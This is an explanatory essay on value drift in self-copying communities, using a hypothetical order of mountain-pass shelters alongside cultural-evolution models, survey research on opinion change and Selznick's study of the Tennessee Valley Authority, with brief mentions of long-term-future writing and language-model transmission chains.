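# Value drift in replicating, locally adapting populations: how doctrine moves away from what founders intended

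## Founder intent, doctrine and the kinds of departure from them

Value drift is the cumulative movement of a population's values away from what its founders intended. People also apply the term to individuals and AI systems, but this report concerns populations of communities that copy themselves, such as a monastery whose monks leave to start another, a commune with branches, or a company that opens the same shop in many towns. Each copy takes along some teaching about how to live or work. Each also meets circumstances the founders did not foresee, and some copies make more copies than others. After enough rounds of copying, the population can hold values its founders would not recognise, even though nobody in it decided to give up the old ones.

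Biologists modelled how the make-up of a replicating population changes, and researchers in cultural evolution applied these models to customs and beliefs. Nunn (2020), in *History as Evolution*, gives that field's standard definition of culture: the knowledge, technology, values, beliefs and norms that can pass across generations and between individuals. Values can be passed on separately from the rest, so a community may inherit a practice and lose the reason for it.

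### A house at a mountain pass

Suppose a dozen people build a house at a mountain pass where travellers have been dying of cold. They want nobody who crosses the mountains to die for lack of shelter, and they write a short rule:

- A lamp burns from dusk to dawn in the window that faces the road.
- The members bar the door at midnight.
- Nobody pays for a bed.
- The house owns no land beyond its garden.
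- When the members number more than twenty-four, twelve of them leave and found a daughter house at another pass, with a copy of the rule.

The daughter houses send out daughters of their own. A century later most houses have no member who ever met a founder.

*Founder intent* means the purposes for which the founders set up the community, as distinct from the rules they wrote to serve those purposes. Here the purpose is to shelter travellers, and the lamp and the barred door are means to it. *Doctrine* is what a house teaches its members as binding, whether or not anyone remembers the reason. The founders barred the door because bandits worked the pass, but they never wrote that reason down, so barring the door can become doctrine in a house where nobody has heard of the bandits. When houses come to teach different things, each form of the doctrine is a *version*. *Replication* is making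 a new house from an existing one and passing on the doctrine, and *fidelity* is the probability that an element of doctrine passes on unchanged. Fidelity can vary between elements, so it can be high for the lamp, which is in the text, and low for the reason behind the barred door, which is only in people's memories.

*Value drift* is any cumulative movement of the population's values away from founder intent, whatever its cause. It is measured against the intent rather than the rule, so forty houses could copy every line of the rule perfectly and still undergo value drift if their members had stopped caring about travellers. Houses whose members still held the founders' values could rewrite every line without drifting.

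### Changed behaviour and changed values

When a house cuts its beds by half in a famine year, its members behave differently, but they may want the same things as before and lack the grain to do them. The obvious check is to wait for a good harvest. If the house then brings the beds back, its values did not change. But if the members have come to like the quiet and leave the beds in the attic, a change they made out of necessity has become a change in the house's purpose.

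The opposite case, in which a house's values change but its conduct does not, is harder to see. A house may go on sheltering travellers, but now for the gifts that grateful merchants send. Its conduct matches the founding house's until a merchant and a penniless traveller arrive together and only one bed is left. Outsiders and historians mostly have conduct to go by, so they will tend to miss this kind of value drift until circumstances force a choice. They will also tend to report value drift in the famine year, although the house's values had not changed then.

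### Conversion and replacement

Suppose two of ten houses have begun to charge for beds, and some generations later ten of twenty charge, so the share has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. At least two histories could produce these totals. In one, every house founded one daughter house with the same policy, which made sixteen free houses and four that charged, and then six of the free houses began to charge. In another, the two charging houses founded eight daughters, the eight free houses founded two, and every daughter kept its parent's policy, so no house ever changed its policy.

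The sociologist Davis, in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, calls these routes conversion, in which people change their opinions, and replacement, in which the mix of people changes. He separated the two in 42 questions from the General Social Survey, a near-annual interview survey of American adults, by sorting respondents into five-year birth groups and following each group from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. Conversion is the change within a group. Of those born around 1951, for instance, 72 per cent gave the tolerant answer on free speech for communists in the early 1970s and 68 per cent did five years later, after which the figure rose five points and stayed there. Replacement happens mainly as new adults in their early twenties enter the population and people over eighty leave it.

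Across the 42 questions, the two processes had opposite effects. Within birth groups, opinion shifted abruptly in a conservative direction in the late 1970s (by roughly four percentage points on the average question, by Davis's rule of thumb) and moved little on balance afterwards. Replacement slowly moved answers to nearly every question in a liberal direction. The net change was slightly liberal, the opposite of what people's changes of mind alone would suggest.

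This pattern is not limited to those years. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* reports that over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and that three decades later the view was so rare that the survey dropped the question. *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, by Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, notes that research attributes a large part of such aggregate change to cohort replacement, with gay rights an apparent exception. Even on gay rights, The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* attributes the growth in tolerance both to the deaths of older conservatives and to people changing their minds.

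When the distinction between conversion and replacement is applied to houses rather than people, how a change is classified depends on the level at which one counts. A house that votes to start charging has converted, but perhaps only because its older members died and the younger ones never shared their scruples, which is replacement within the house. A daughter house founded with a garbled rule counts as replacement, since no existing house changed anything. Replacement among houses therefore includes both old versions of the rule multiplying at different rates and new versions appearing.

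Davis also acknowledges that his method cannot show whether people converted because they grew older or because the times changed. The same question arises when a house relaxes its rule after fifty years.

### Chance and direction

The charging houses left more daughter houses, perhaps because avalanches happened to destroy more of the free ones, or perhaps because fees paid for better roofs that kept the charging houses standing long enough to found others.

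Biologists have an exact definition of the difference between drift and selection, though they still dispute it. In the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces through the work of Beatty, Hodge and Millstein, a process is drift when the heritable differences between organisms play no causal part in which of them reproduce more, and selection when they do. The definition depends only on the process, so a selection process that happens to favour the worse-equipped is still selection. Either process can produce the same shares, so even with a complete count of versions among the houses, we can't tell whether chance was at work unless we also know whether the fee had anything to do with the roof.

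*Random drift* is the part of value drift that comes from chance in who is copied and what is copied. Examples are the avalanches and a scribe accidentally skipping a line. The rest is directed change, which can happen without anyone steering it. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi) gives the spread of agriculture as an example. Farming societies fed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights over it, and foragers had to move away, die out or take up farming themselves. The change had a definite direction and happened through both replacement and conversion, though on Assadi's reading no one chose it.

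Writers use the word "drift" for nearly all of these kinds of departure. *Value drift*, an entry on a website for AI alignment research, applies it to changes in the goals of a person or an AI system, often unintended ones. The opening post of *Is value drift net positive net negative or neither*, a discussion among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), reports one definition that covers any change in values and another that covers only a loss of altruistic motivation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "cultural drift", in which whole cultures slide into maladaptive habits. From here on, "value drift" means the whole movement away from founder intent, and "random drift" means only the part due to chance. Neither term implies that the movement is bad.

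### Three awkward cases

Suppose a traveller knocks at one in the morning in a blizzard, and the member on watch unbars the door. She has broken the rule that the door is barred at midnight, but she did so to serve the rule's purpose. This isn't value drift, and it wouldn't be if the house abolished the rule out of concern for travellers. But a house that wants to drop an inconvenient rule will give the same explanation, and the next generation learns from the explanation as well as the action.

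Now suppose engineers open a tunnel lower down. Nobody crosses the pass any more, and every night the members light the lamp. It would be easy to put this down to stupidity, but Nunn sets out a small model in which copying of this kind does as well as thinking. People choose between two practices. The right one for the conditions of the day earns β and the wrong one loses β. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which a coin toss decides the conditions afresh. Some people pay a cost κ to find out which practice is right. The rest, the traditionalists, copy a random member of the previous generation for free. When few people copy, copying pays, because most models have checked the facts; as copiers multiply, they increasingly copy each other. The two strategies earn the same when the share of traditionalists is

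x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)),

as long as Δ is below κ/β. If checking costs half of what the right practice earns, and a shock comes in one generation out of ten, x* is about 89 per cent. In the long run about a quarter of those traditionalists, or 22 per cent of everyone, will be following a practice that no longer suits the conditions, and on average they will be no worse off than the people who check.

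We should therefore expect a population that copies sensibly to sometimes keep a lamp lit above an empty road. Whether this is value drift depends on what the members would do if someone told them about the tunnel. If they would move the lamp to the tunnel mouth, they have the founders' values and an outdated belief. If they would keep it burning where it is because lighting lamps is what a good house does, they no longer share the founders' purpose, even though their doctrine hasn't changed.

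The definition is hardest to apply when the founders did not share a single intent. Suppose one founder wanted to save travellers, while another wanted the members to live hard, useful lives and saw helping travellers as a way to do that. As long as people crossed the pass, one rule served both purposes and the founders never had to choose between them. Once the tunnel opens, the members who move and the members who stay can each claim to be following one of the founders. In such a case, it seems best to treat founder intent as a range. A change in emphasis from one founder's purpose to another's stays within the range, and only movement outside it is value drift.

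Worse, the only surviving account of the founders' purposes may be one that their successors wrote sixty years later, after the house had begun to accept fees, and it may say that the founders accepted gifts. In that case the standard for measuring drift has itself drifted. Historians have a real dispute of this kind over the founding documents of the Cistercians, a monastic order that began in 1098. A late account is good evidence of doctrine at the time of writing, but as evidence of the founders' intent it needs support from an earlier source.

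### Three tests of loyalty

People who argue about whether a house has stayed loyal usually have one of three tests in mind. They may go by the letter of the rule, by the purpose the founders stated, or by what the founders would endorse if they knew all the relevant facts. In easy cases the tests agree. In these they do not:

| What the house does | Letter of the rule | Stated purpose | Informed endorsement |
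|---|---|---|---|
| Unbars the door after midnight in a blizzard | Disloyal | Loyal | Loyal |
| Keeps the lamp lit above the abandoned road | Loyal | Pointless | Disloyal, unless the founders valued the discipline for itself |
| Charges rich guests to pay for poor ones | Disloyal | Loyal, if more travellers find shelter | Depends on why the founders banned payment |
| Moves to a city and shelters the homeless | Disloyal | Disloyal: nobody there is crossing mountains | Perhaps loyal, if the pass was only where the founders first saw the need |

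The letter is easy to check, even for a new member or a hostile visitor, but it goes wrong as soon as circumstances change. The stated purpose can still be applied then, but the result depends on how broadly the founders phrased it. In the case of the move to the city, writing "people without shelter" instead of "travellers" would have led to the opposite verdict.

Informed endorsement avoids both problems but has a worse one. The founders are dead, so someone else has to judge what they would endorse, and it is unclear how much we should assume they know. If they knew about the tunnel, they would surely put out the lamp. But if they knew everything, including each argument and experience that changed their descendants' minds, they might simply come to think as their descendants do, and then no house could ever fail the test. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*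 faces the same difficulty. It defines goal preservation as the prevention of goal drift "except perhaps in cases where its current goals approve of goal changes", so how much change the definition allows depends heavily on that exception. A workable compromise is to correct the founders' beliefs about the world but leave their ends unchanged. Value drift in the sense defined above is movement away from those ends.

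### Why the distant future comes into it

Writers on the long-term future care about value drift because they want to know whether anyone can influence that future. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, addresses a common objection to trying to improve the far future rather than just ensure that there is one. The objection is that, over long enough periods, the effects of anything done now will "wash out". Whether they do depends largely on how well values survive copying.

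Tomasik argues that if competing values stay fixed and only their shares of influence change, a value's expected future share is roughly proportional to its share today. It then makes sense to win adherents now, even though no one can foresee the course of events. Among the houses, if chance alone decides who founds daughters and every daughter copies faithfully, adding free houses early raises their expected share at any later date. Selection would break this proportionality, since some versions would gain share because of what they teach. Mutation weakens the case for early influence even more. If most of today's values have been replaced in a thousand years, Tomasik argues, a larger share now is no reason to expect a larger share then.

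Opinions differ on which of these futures to expect. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* holds that values could one day pass perfectly from one generation to the next. This would make lock-in possible, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time and resist change from within. Tomasik is inclined to think that values are hard to preserve for long. He adds that even if they are eventually preserved, so much may change first that they would be almost completely alien to people alive now.

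## Chance and bias in copying

Doctrine can change even if every house faces the same local conditions and no outside pressure. Copyists make mistakes, and learners fill gaps in what they were taught with whatever already seems natural to them. Copying mistakes change doctrine in all directions, but learners with the same expectations tend to fill gaps in similar ways, which moves doctrine in one direction.

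### Errors that add up

Suppose the rule has grown to 100 provisions, and a copyist gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A whole copy is perfect with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so most daughter houses start with at least one mistake. Their own daughter houses then copy those mistakes. A given provision survives fifty successive copyings unchanged with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so we should expect about 60 of the 100 provisions to read as the founders wrote them, ignoring the rare slip that undoes an earlier one.

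Two lines of houses that separate at the founding will lose different provisions. After fifty copyings each, only about 37 of the 100 provisions would still have the founders' wording in both lines. Small gains in fidelity have a large effect over that many copyings. If each provision had a 0.999 chance of being copied correctly each time, about 95 of the 100 would survive in each line.

This arithmetic assumes that copyists don't think about what they copy. A member who understands what the lamp is for will notice that a lamp lit "from dawn to dusk" helps nobody, and she will correct the text. But she can only correct it to fit what she thinks the house is for, and if she is wrong about that, her corrections will do more damage than a careless scribe's mistakes.

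### Random drift among houses

Suppose a population has N houses, and in each generation N new houses replace the old ones, each copying the doctrine of an old house picked at random. Some old houses are copied several times and others not at all. If a share p of the houses charge for beds, and charging does not affect which houses are copied, the expected share in the next generation is still p, but the actual share varies around it with variance p(1 − p)/N. The standard deviation is about nine percentage points with 20 houses, four of which charge, and under three with 200 houses and the same share.

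Each generation copies only the one before it, so nothing pulls the share of houses that charge back to where it started. The share keeps drifting until every house charges or none does. A neutral version, meaning one that has no effect on how often houses get copied, has a probability of taking over equal to its starting share. This is because all the houses will eventually descend from a single house of today, and each of the 20 houses is equally likely to be that ancestor. Four of them charge, so the chance that the ancestor charges is four in twenty. The free version therefore has a one-in-five chance of disappearing, even though 80 per cent of houses start with it and nobody objects to it.

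New copying errors start the process again. If each of N houses miscopies a given provision with probability μ, the population produces Nμ new versions of it per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. The N cancels, so in the long run the whole population replaces the provision at a rate of μ per generation, or about once every hundred generations if fidelity is 0.99. Founding more houses slows each takeover without making takeovers less frequent in the long run.

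### Founding parties

Chance also affects which views reach a new house when the parent house sends out a small party. Suppose a tenth of the members of a large house hold some view, and five people leave for reasons unconnected with it. The chance that none of the five holds the view is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. For the party of twelve that the founders' rule prescribes, it is 0.28. Biologists call this the founder effect. Knowledge can be lost in the same way. If one member in ten remembers that the door is barred because of bandits, most parties of five will keep barring it without anyone who can explain why.

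Chance can also make a rare view more common. If at least one of the party of five holds the view, its share in the new house is at least 20 per cent, double its share in the parent house. An eccentric minority in the parent house can therefore become a serious faction in the daughter house.

Chance at a population's founding can matter even where selection is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by the biologist Maxime Lamotte of more than 900 populations of a land snail. Lamotte accepted that camouflage favoured some shell colours in some places, but still gave considerable weight to the accidental mix of colours among the first snails to arrive.

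In real communities, though, people seldom leave at random. If restless members volunteer to go, or the head of the house sends away people she finds tiresome, daughter houses will differ from their parent houses in a predictable direction, not through random drift.

### Names, pots and patents

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, tested whether random copying could account for real cultural records. In their model, each of N individuals copies someone from the previous time step or, with probability μ, invents something new. Simulations of 125 to 1,000 individuals produced a great many rare variants and a few enormously popular ones. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the distribution of popularity is close to a straight line, whose slope depends only on the product Nμ. This product also determines the variety expected at any one time, since two individuals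 picked at random have the same variant with probability 1/(1 + 2Nμ). If houses miscopy a provision one time in a hundred and every error creates an entirely new version, this probability is 71 per cent in a population of 20 houses and 20 per cent in a population of 200.

First names fitted well. A sample of 6.3 million people from the 1990 United States census contained 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones, and both sets lay close to a straight line. From the ratio of those counts, Bentley and colleagues predicted that the slope would be 0.13 steeper for girls than for boys. Separate records of babies' names showed a difference of 0.14.

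Their second case resembles the houses more closely. From about 5300 to 4850 BC, farmers lived along a short stretch of the Merzbach, a river in western Germany, in a founding settlement and several others that had probably split off from it. Archaeologists have identified 35 types of decorative motif on their pots, and the frequencies also fit random copying. The slopes at four sites were nearly identical, whereas the smaller settlements should have had flatter slopes if each had copied only its own pots. Bentley and colleagues infer that potters copied one another up and down the valley as a single population. Daughter settlements within walking distance of each other had apparently not become separate lines of transmission, at least for pottery.

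Random copying fitted citations between patents less well. Too few patents had only one or two citations, and the slopes were too steep for the simulation to reproduce, perhaps because patent offices make applicants cite relevant earlier work. In *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004) also found that random copying accounts for the popularity of breeds in the United States over fifty years, except for large swings in some breeds.

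A good fit does not rule out selection, because selection in a fluctuating environment can produce patterns indistinguishable from those of chance, as Bentley and colleagues acknowledge. The expected pattern is also open to revision. O'Dwyer and Kandler, who re-examined this kind of test, derive a straight section with a constant slope followed by a sharp falling-off, whereas the slope in the earlier simulations varied with Nμ. Moreover, with names and pot decorations, one option usually serves as well as another. Random drift is a believable explanation for the colour of the members' cloaks, but a less believable one for whether travellers pay, since payment affects the upkeep of the roof, the food and who comes to the door.

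Random copying inevitably makes some variants very popular even though they are no better than the rest (Bentley 2007). This applies to doctrine too, so if nine houses in ten follow a practice, that is poor evidence that it works or that the founders wanted it.

### The pull of what learners expect

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *Explaining Culture* (1996) that people rarely copy ideas directly. They see a sample of what others say and do, and rebuild the idea using what they already know. If most people's reconstructions err in the same direction, the population moves towards certain forms, which Sperber called attractors. This process, known as cultural attraction, has a direction, unlike random drift, and unlike selection it doesn't require any version to leave more copies than another.

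Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result about where such a process ends. They were studying language, but they extend the conclusion to legends, religious concepts and social norms. Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, a probability for every possible version before seeing any evidence, and then adjusts each version's probability in proportion to how well that version predicts what the teacher does. The learner adopts a version, acts on it, and becomes the next learner's teacher.

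Take two versions of the doctrine on gifts. In one a good house refuses gifts, and in the other it accepts them. Members slip up one time in ten and do the opposite of what they believe. Novices arrive thinking it rude to turn down a present, so they give "refuse" a prior probability of only 0.2. A novice now watches her teacher respond to one gift. If he refuses it, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "refuse" to

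(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

If he accepts it, the probability falls to 0.03. Suppose she samples, which means that she adopts each version with exactly the probability she now gives it. A teacher who believes in refusing then produces a novice who believes the same with probability 0.63, and a teacher who believes in accepting produces a refuser with probability 0.09. Repeating this step from a founder who believed firmly in refusing gives the following chances that the latest novice still does:

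| Novices since the founder | Each watches one gift | Each watches five gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 97% |
| 10 | 20% | 73% |
| 50 | 20% | 30% |
| 100 | 20% | 21% |

Both columns end at 20 per cent, which is the prior. If the founder had believed in accepting gifts, the columns would rise to the same figure. More thorough teaching greatly slows the movement but does not change the end point.

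Suppose that teachers already hold the two versions in the proportions of the novices' prior, 20 to 80. Novices will then see refusals 26 per cent of the time, exactly as often as they expected. When evidence turns up as often as a Bayesian expects, her updates cancel out on average: 0.26 × 0.69 plus 0.74 × 0.03 is about 0.2. The next generation therefore holds the versions in the same proportions. If any version can eventually turn into any other, and the chain doesn't cycle, only one set of proportions can persist in this way, and the chain approaches it from any starting point. Griffiths and Kalish also explain this intuitively by noting that the prior affects every learner, while the first teacher's lesson enters the chain only once.

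Each line of houses keeps switching between versions, but the proportion of lines refusing gifts eventually settles at about one in five. That proportion would be the same if the founder had taught the opposite, so the lines that refuse gifts by then are not preserving anything from the founder.

### What the result assumes

The proof requires all learners to share the same prior, learn and teach in the same way, and know how reliably teachers act on their beliefs. It also assumes that each learner has one teacher from the previous generation, although Griffiths and Kalish show that a large population in which everyone learns from a random member ends up with the same proportions of each version if all versions have equal fitness.

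Drift towards the prior also requires errors. If members never slipped and the two versions never led to the same behaviour, every novice would identify her teacher's version with certainty, and the founder's version would last forever. High but imperfect fidelity only delays the drift.

The most important assumption is that learners sample, adopting each version with the probability they assign to it. If they instead adopt whichever version they think most probable, the outcome depends on how much evidence passes between generations, and the chain can exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose that both versions lead to the same behaviour on half of the occasions a novice observes, and that on the rest members slip one time in twenty. A novice who has seen nothing decisive goes with the version she already favours. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, about 95 per cent of learners end up with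 the favoured version, whether the initial preference for it was 51 per cent or 94. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people's choices often match probabilities, as a sampler's would, but they leave open which kind of learner better describes people acquiring a language. Weak biases among a house's recruits could therefore have either weak or overwhelming effects, depending on how the recruits learn.

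"Bias" here means anything that makes a version easier to adopt. *Model 16*, a tutorial on simulating these chains, includes expectations that are innate, cognitively attractive or culturally acquired. Culturally acquired expectations matter most for a house that recruits from the villages below. If the villagers come to think it normal to charge strangers, the house's long-run doctrine moves in that direction even if its teaching methods stay the same.

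### Chains in the laboratory

An experiment at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested the prediction on 288 psychology students. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. Students did 50 trials with feedback, then 50 without. Their answers in the second 50 became the "correct" answers for the next student, who did not know this. The students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains began with a rule in which height rose with width, eight with a rule in which height fell as width rose, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. Earlier research had found that people readily learn rising straight lines and have more trouble with other relationships.

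In 28 of the 32 chains, the answers settled on a rising straight line within a few generations. Excluding the eight chains that began with a rising line, the count is 20 of 24. Of the other four chains, three ended with a falling line and one had not settled after nine students. The falling lines are compatible with the theory if people give them some prior probability, smaller than that of rising lines, but nine generations are too few to measure the final proportions.

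The students in this experiment were learning a rule about the heights of bars and had no reason to care what the first teacher wanted. Members of a religious order have a motive to resist their own expectations, so the speed of change in the laboratory can't be used to estimate its speed in a monastery. The experiment does show that people who are honestly trying to reproduce what they saw can replace it within a few generations with something they found easier to learn.

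Researchers have also run similar chains with language models instead of people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had a version of ChatGPT retell material from earlier human experiments, and it favoured much the same content that people do, including threats, bad news and gender stereotypes. Such models learn from human writing, so this is hardly independent confirmation of the human findings. Perez and colleagues (2024) passed texts from model to model and tracked properties such as length and toxicity. They also found attractors, which were stronger when the instructions were open-ended than when they tightly constrained the task.

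### Texts, originals and many teachers

A natural objection to comparing a religious order to a game of whispers is that the order has a written rule, its members can consult the original, and novices learn from everybody in the house.

Writing makes copying more accurate. But *How Cultural Transmission Through Objects Impacts Inferences About Cultural Evolution* points out that when ideas pass entirely through objects, errors can enter both when one person puts an idea into an object and when another gets it out. The founders made the first kind of error when they left the bandits out of the rule, and no later scribe could repair it. A reader who takes "nobody pays for a bed" to permit generous gifts may be making the second kind, even with a flawless copy.

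Copying from the original does more to keep errors from accumulating. If every house copies the founders' own manuscript at a fidelity of 0.99, each new copy has about 99 of its 100 provisions correct, even in the fiftieth generation, because no house inherits another's mistakes. Founders can also build in checks like those that let computers repair damaged files. Consulting the original also changes the Bayesian chain. A novice who reads the founders' text and watches her teacher is like a learner whose prior already takes the text into account, so by the same proof the chain converges on that updated prior. If the text is as good evidence for refusing gifts as one witnessed refusal, the long-run share of refusers rises from 20 to 69 per cent. If it is as good as two, the share rises to 95 per cent.

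The objection therefore holds wherever the founders wrote clearly and readers still understand the words as the founders did. Where the text fits both versions equally well, it has no effect, and the share returns to 20 per cent. For example, if a rule about payment doesn't mention gifts, recruits rely on what they already believe about gifts.

Learning from several teachers reduces random error. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, imagine a young hunter who looks at the arrows of the three most successful hunters and makes his own to the average length. They use the example to show that culture can evolve without exact replication, but averaging three arrows also cuts the variance of independent errors to a third. The gain is larger with written provisions. A house that compares three independent copies, each 99 per cent reliable, and follows the majority will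 get a provision wrong about three times in ten thousand.

Copies that descend from the same faulty manuscript, however, will share the fault. Teachers who share a bias will also agree on an error: if all three remember the rule as a little more polite than it was, their average will be too polite as well. Having several teachers does give a novice more evidence, which slows the drift toward the prior. In models where learners choose a single version after watching several people, the final proportions no longer match the prior exactly. This weakens the theorem, but the founder still doesn't control the outcome.

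The sealed chain also leaves out what members of a house learn from the people who come to its door. In later models and experiments, the structure of the world affected what learners passed on, and the chains converged on a result that depended on both that structure and the learners' expectations. A novice who helps carry a half-frozen man in from the road learns what the house is for, whatever her teacher told her, but one at a pass with mild winters may never have that experience.

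## Local adaptation: how fitting in can change what a community is for

Members of a house also learn from their surroundings, which differ from place to place. Suppose the mother house at the pass sends out two parties of twelve. Both take the same rule and want what the founders wanted. One settles where the road comes down into a desert, and the other in the city where the road ends.

Desert travellers walk at night to escape the heat and arrive around dawn, so the desert house no longer bars its door at midnight. It also buys the land around a well, although the rule forbids it to own anything beyond its garden. In the city, nobody can pick out one lamp among hundreds, so the members put theirs out and send someone to the city gate at dusk to look for people coming off the mountain road. They also limit how long a guest may stay, because otherwise people who could rent a room elsewhere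 would fill the beds.

Soon the two houses' rules have few provisions in common. Yet if the two groups changed places, each would adopt the other's rule within a season, for the same reasons. These changes are *local adaptations*, which a community makes because they work better in its circumstances. The two houses still want the same thing, and the founders would have no reason to object to either.

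The two groups' values diverge only when they would no longer adopt each other's rules if they switched places. If the desert members moved to the city and still looked for a well to guard, something other than desert conditions would have to explain their behavior.

### Learning and passing on

Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), modelled how local changes build up. People inherit a practice, adjust it in the light of experience and pass on the adjusted form, so each generation starts where the last one stopped. Boyd and Richerson called this *guided variation*. In a simple version, a generation inherits a practice x, finds that H works best where it lives, and moves a fraction a of the way there:

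x′ = x + a(H − x)

Suppose the mother house lets a traveller stay for up to ten nights, because snow can close the pass for that long. In the city, where snow traps nobody, a limit of two nights would shelter the most people. If each generation of members there closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the current limit and two nights, the city's limit falls to 4.6 nights after five generations and 2.9 after ten. Like cultural attraction, this change has a direction, and here local conditions determine it.

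But which limit "works best" depends on what the members are trying to do. A group that judges a limit by how many travellers find a bed will move toward two nights, while one that judges it by how quiet the evenings are will move toward none. After one generation the first group allows 8.4 nights and the second 8, so a visitor could hardly tell which had changed its purpose. Even after ten generations, when the limits are 2.9 and 1.1, each group can point to local conditions to explain its number.

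Guided variation therefore serves the founders' purpose as long as members use that purpose as their standard. Local adaptation can also change the standard by changing what members care about, who the members are, or whose approval they need.

### From new rules to new aims

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described the change in what members care about. An organisation that depends on rules needs its officials to follow them reliably, so it trains them to feel strongly about the rules and rewards them for conforming. To be safe, it instils more devotion than the work requires. The officials then come to value obedience to the rules for its own sake, which Merton called the *displacement of goals*, and they cling to the rules even in cases that the people who wrote them never imagined.

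Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, even though he went with an American expedition. If the requirement existed to show attachment to the country, his absence was better evidence of it than staying at home would have been. Merton explained how goals could become displaced and illustrated it with cases like this one, but he did not measure how often it happens.

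At the desert house, people would die if the well ran dry, so the older members train the younger ones to part with water reluctantly. This saves lives in most years. But a member with enough of this training may hesitate to give water to a dying man. Once the house teaches guarding the well as a duty, even novices who have never seen the well run low are bound by it.

A practice can also change a single house through replacement, by affecting who joins. The desert house sleeps through the hot afternoons, which attracts people who like silence. Suppose the house has 24 members, and two of them, picked by chance, leave or die each year. Two recruits take their places, and three-quarters of recruits come for the silence. After thirteen years, people who came for the silence should be a slight majority, even if no member has changed their mind. If travellers then start arriving in the afternoon,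 the house may well vote to keep its door shut until evening.

The third route is the influence of neighbours. The desert house needs fodder and protection, and the clan that supplies them would like it to turn away travellers from a rival clan. At first the members may regard this as a concession they make to stay open. But members who get on well with the clan will be more useful to the house, and will probably come to run it. Some of the clan's sons may join. Eventually the people deciding whom to admit may themselves want to keep the rival clan out.

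### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The best-known study of how allies can change a community's aims is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). It examines the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the American South. Barnes's *TVA After 40 Years* describes a region larger than England and Scotland combined, where loggers had cut most of the forest, one-crop farming had worn out the topsoil, and incomes were less than half the national average. The agency built dams and sold electricity, but its founders expected it to do more. The Social Welfare History Project's *The Tennessee Valley Authority* lists conservation, regional planning, agricultural development and help for the poor among President Roosevelt's interests in the scheme.

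Selznick did his fieldwork in 1942 and 1943, interviewing staff and reading internal files. The agency's leaders had a doctrine they called the grass-roots approach, under which a federal body should work through the region's existing institutions so that local people could take part in its decisions. In farming, those institutions were the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which sent an adviser to each county. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.

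TVA had the colleges run its fertiliser programme on demonstration farms, and it staffed its own agricultural department with people who shared their outlook. These staff came to represent the colleges inside the agency. Selznick found that the programme mostly reached farmers who were already doing well and did little for tenants and black farmers. The agricultural staff also resisted two other federal agencies, one that promoted soil conservation and one that lent money to poor farmers. Inside TVA, they fought the policy of buying a wide strip of land around each reservoir and keeping it public for conservation, and the agency eventually cut back its purchases.

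Selznick called this process *co-optation*, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. TVA faced such a threat from private power companies, which wanted it gone. Besharov and Khurana (2012), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, note that the alliance won TVA powerful local and national supporters, who kept it going long enough to build up its electricity business. But according to their summary of Selznick, the alliance also led TVA to defend relatively prosperous farmers and oppose conservation policies it was supposed to promote.

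He also distinguished formal from informal co-optation, which may be the most useful part of the book for detecting value drift. In *Dusty Books?*, Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018) highlight his claim that the two serve different purposes. An organisation that wants to look legitimate gives outsiders a public seat and some of the administrative burden, but often no power. When it really shares power, it tends to do so informally, because yielding to private interests looks improper. Putting a clan elder on the desert house's council may therefore change very little, while a quiet understanding with the man who sells it fodder could change a great deal without being recorded in any written rule.

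*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields*, a 2021 chapter, describes co-optation differently, as leaders inviting others to share power in order to look legitimate while keeping the power they already have. This kind of co-optation need not change the leaders' values. The two accounts are compatible if the chapter is describing leaders strong enough to hand out seats without real power, whereas TVA's leaders needed support they could get only by making real concessions. If so, we should expect a weak community to adopt more of its allies' aims than a strong one, which would make young daughter houses especially vulnerable.

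The book studies only one agency, so it can show that the process is possible and in what order its steps occur. Selznick could trace who joined the agricultural department, what they argued for and which policies then changed. He could also roughly compare two programmes within the agency, because the electricity programme kept much closer to its original aims than the farm programme did over the same years. But the two programmes faced different opponents and differed in many other ways. The study also can't show whether, without the alliance, TVA would have survived with its conservation policy intact or Congress would have abolished it.

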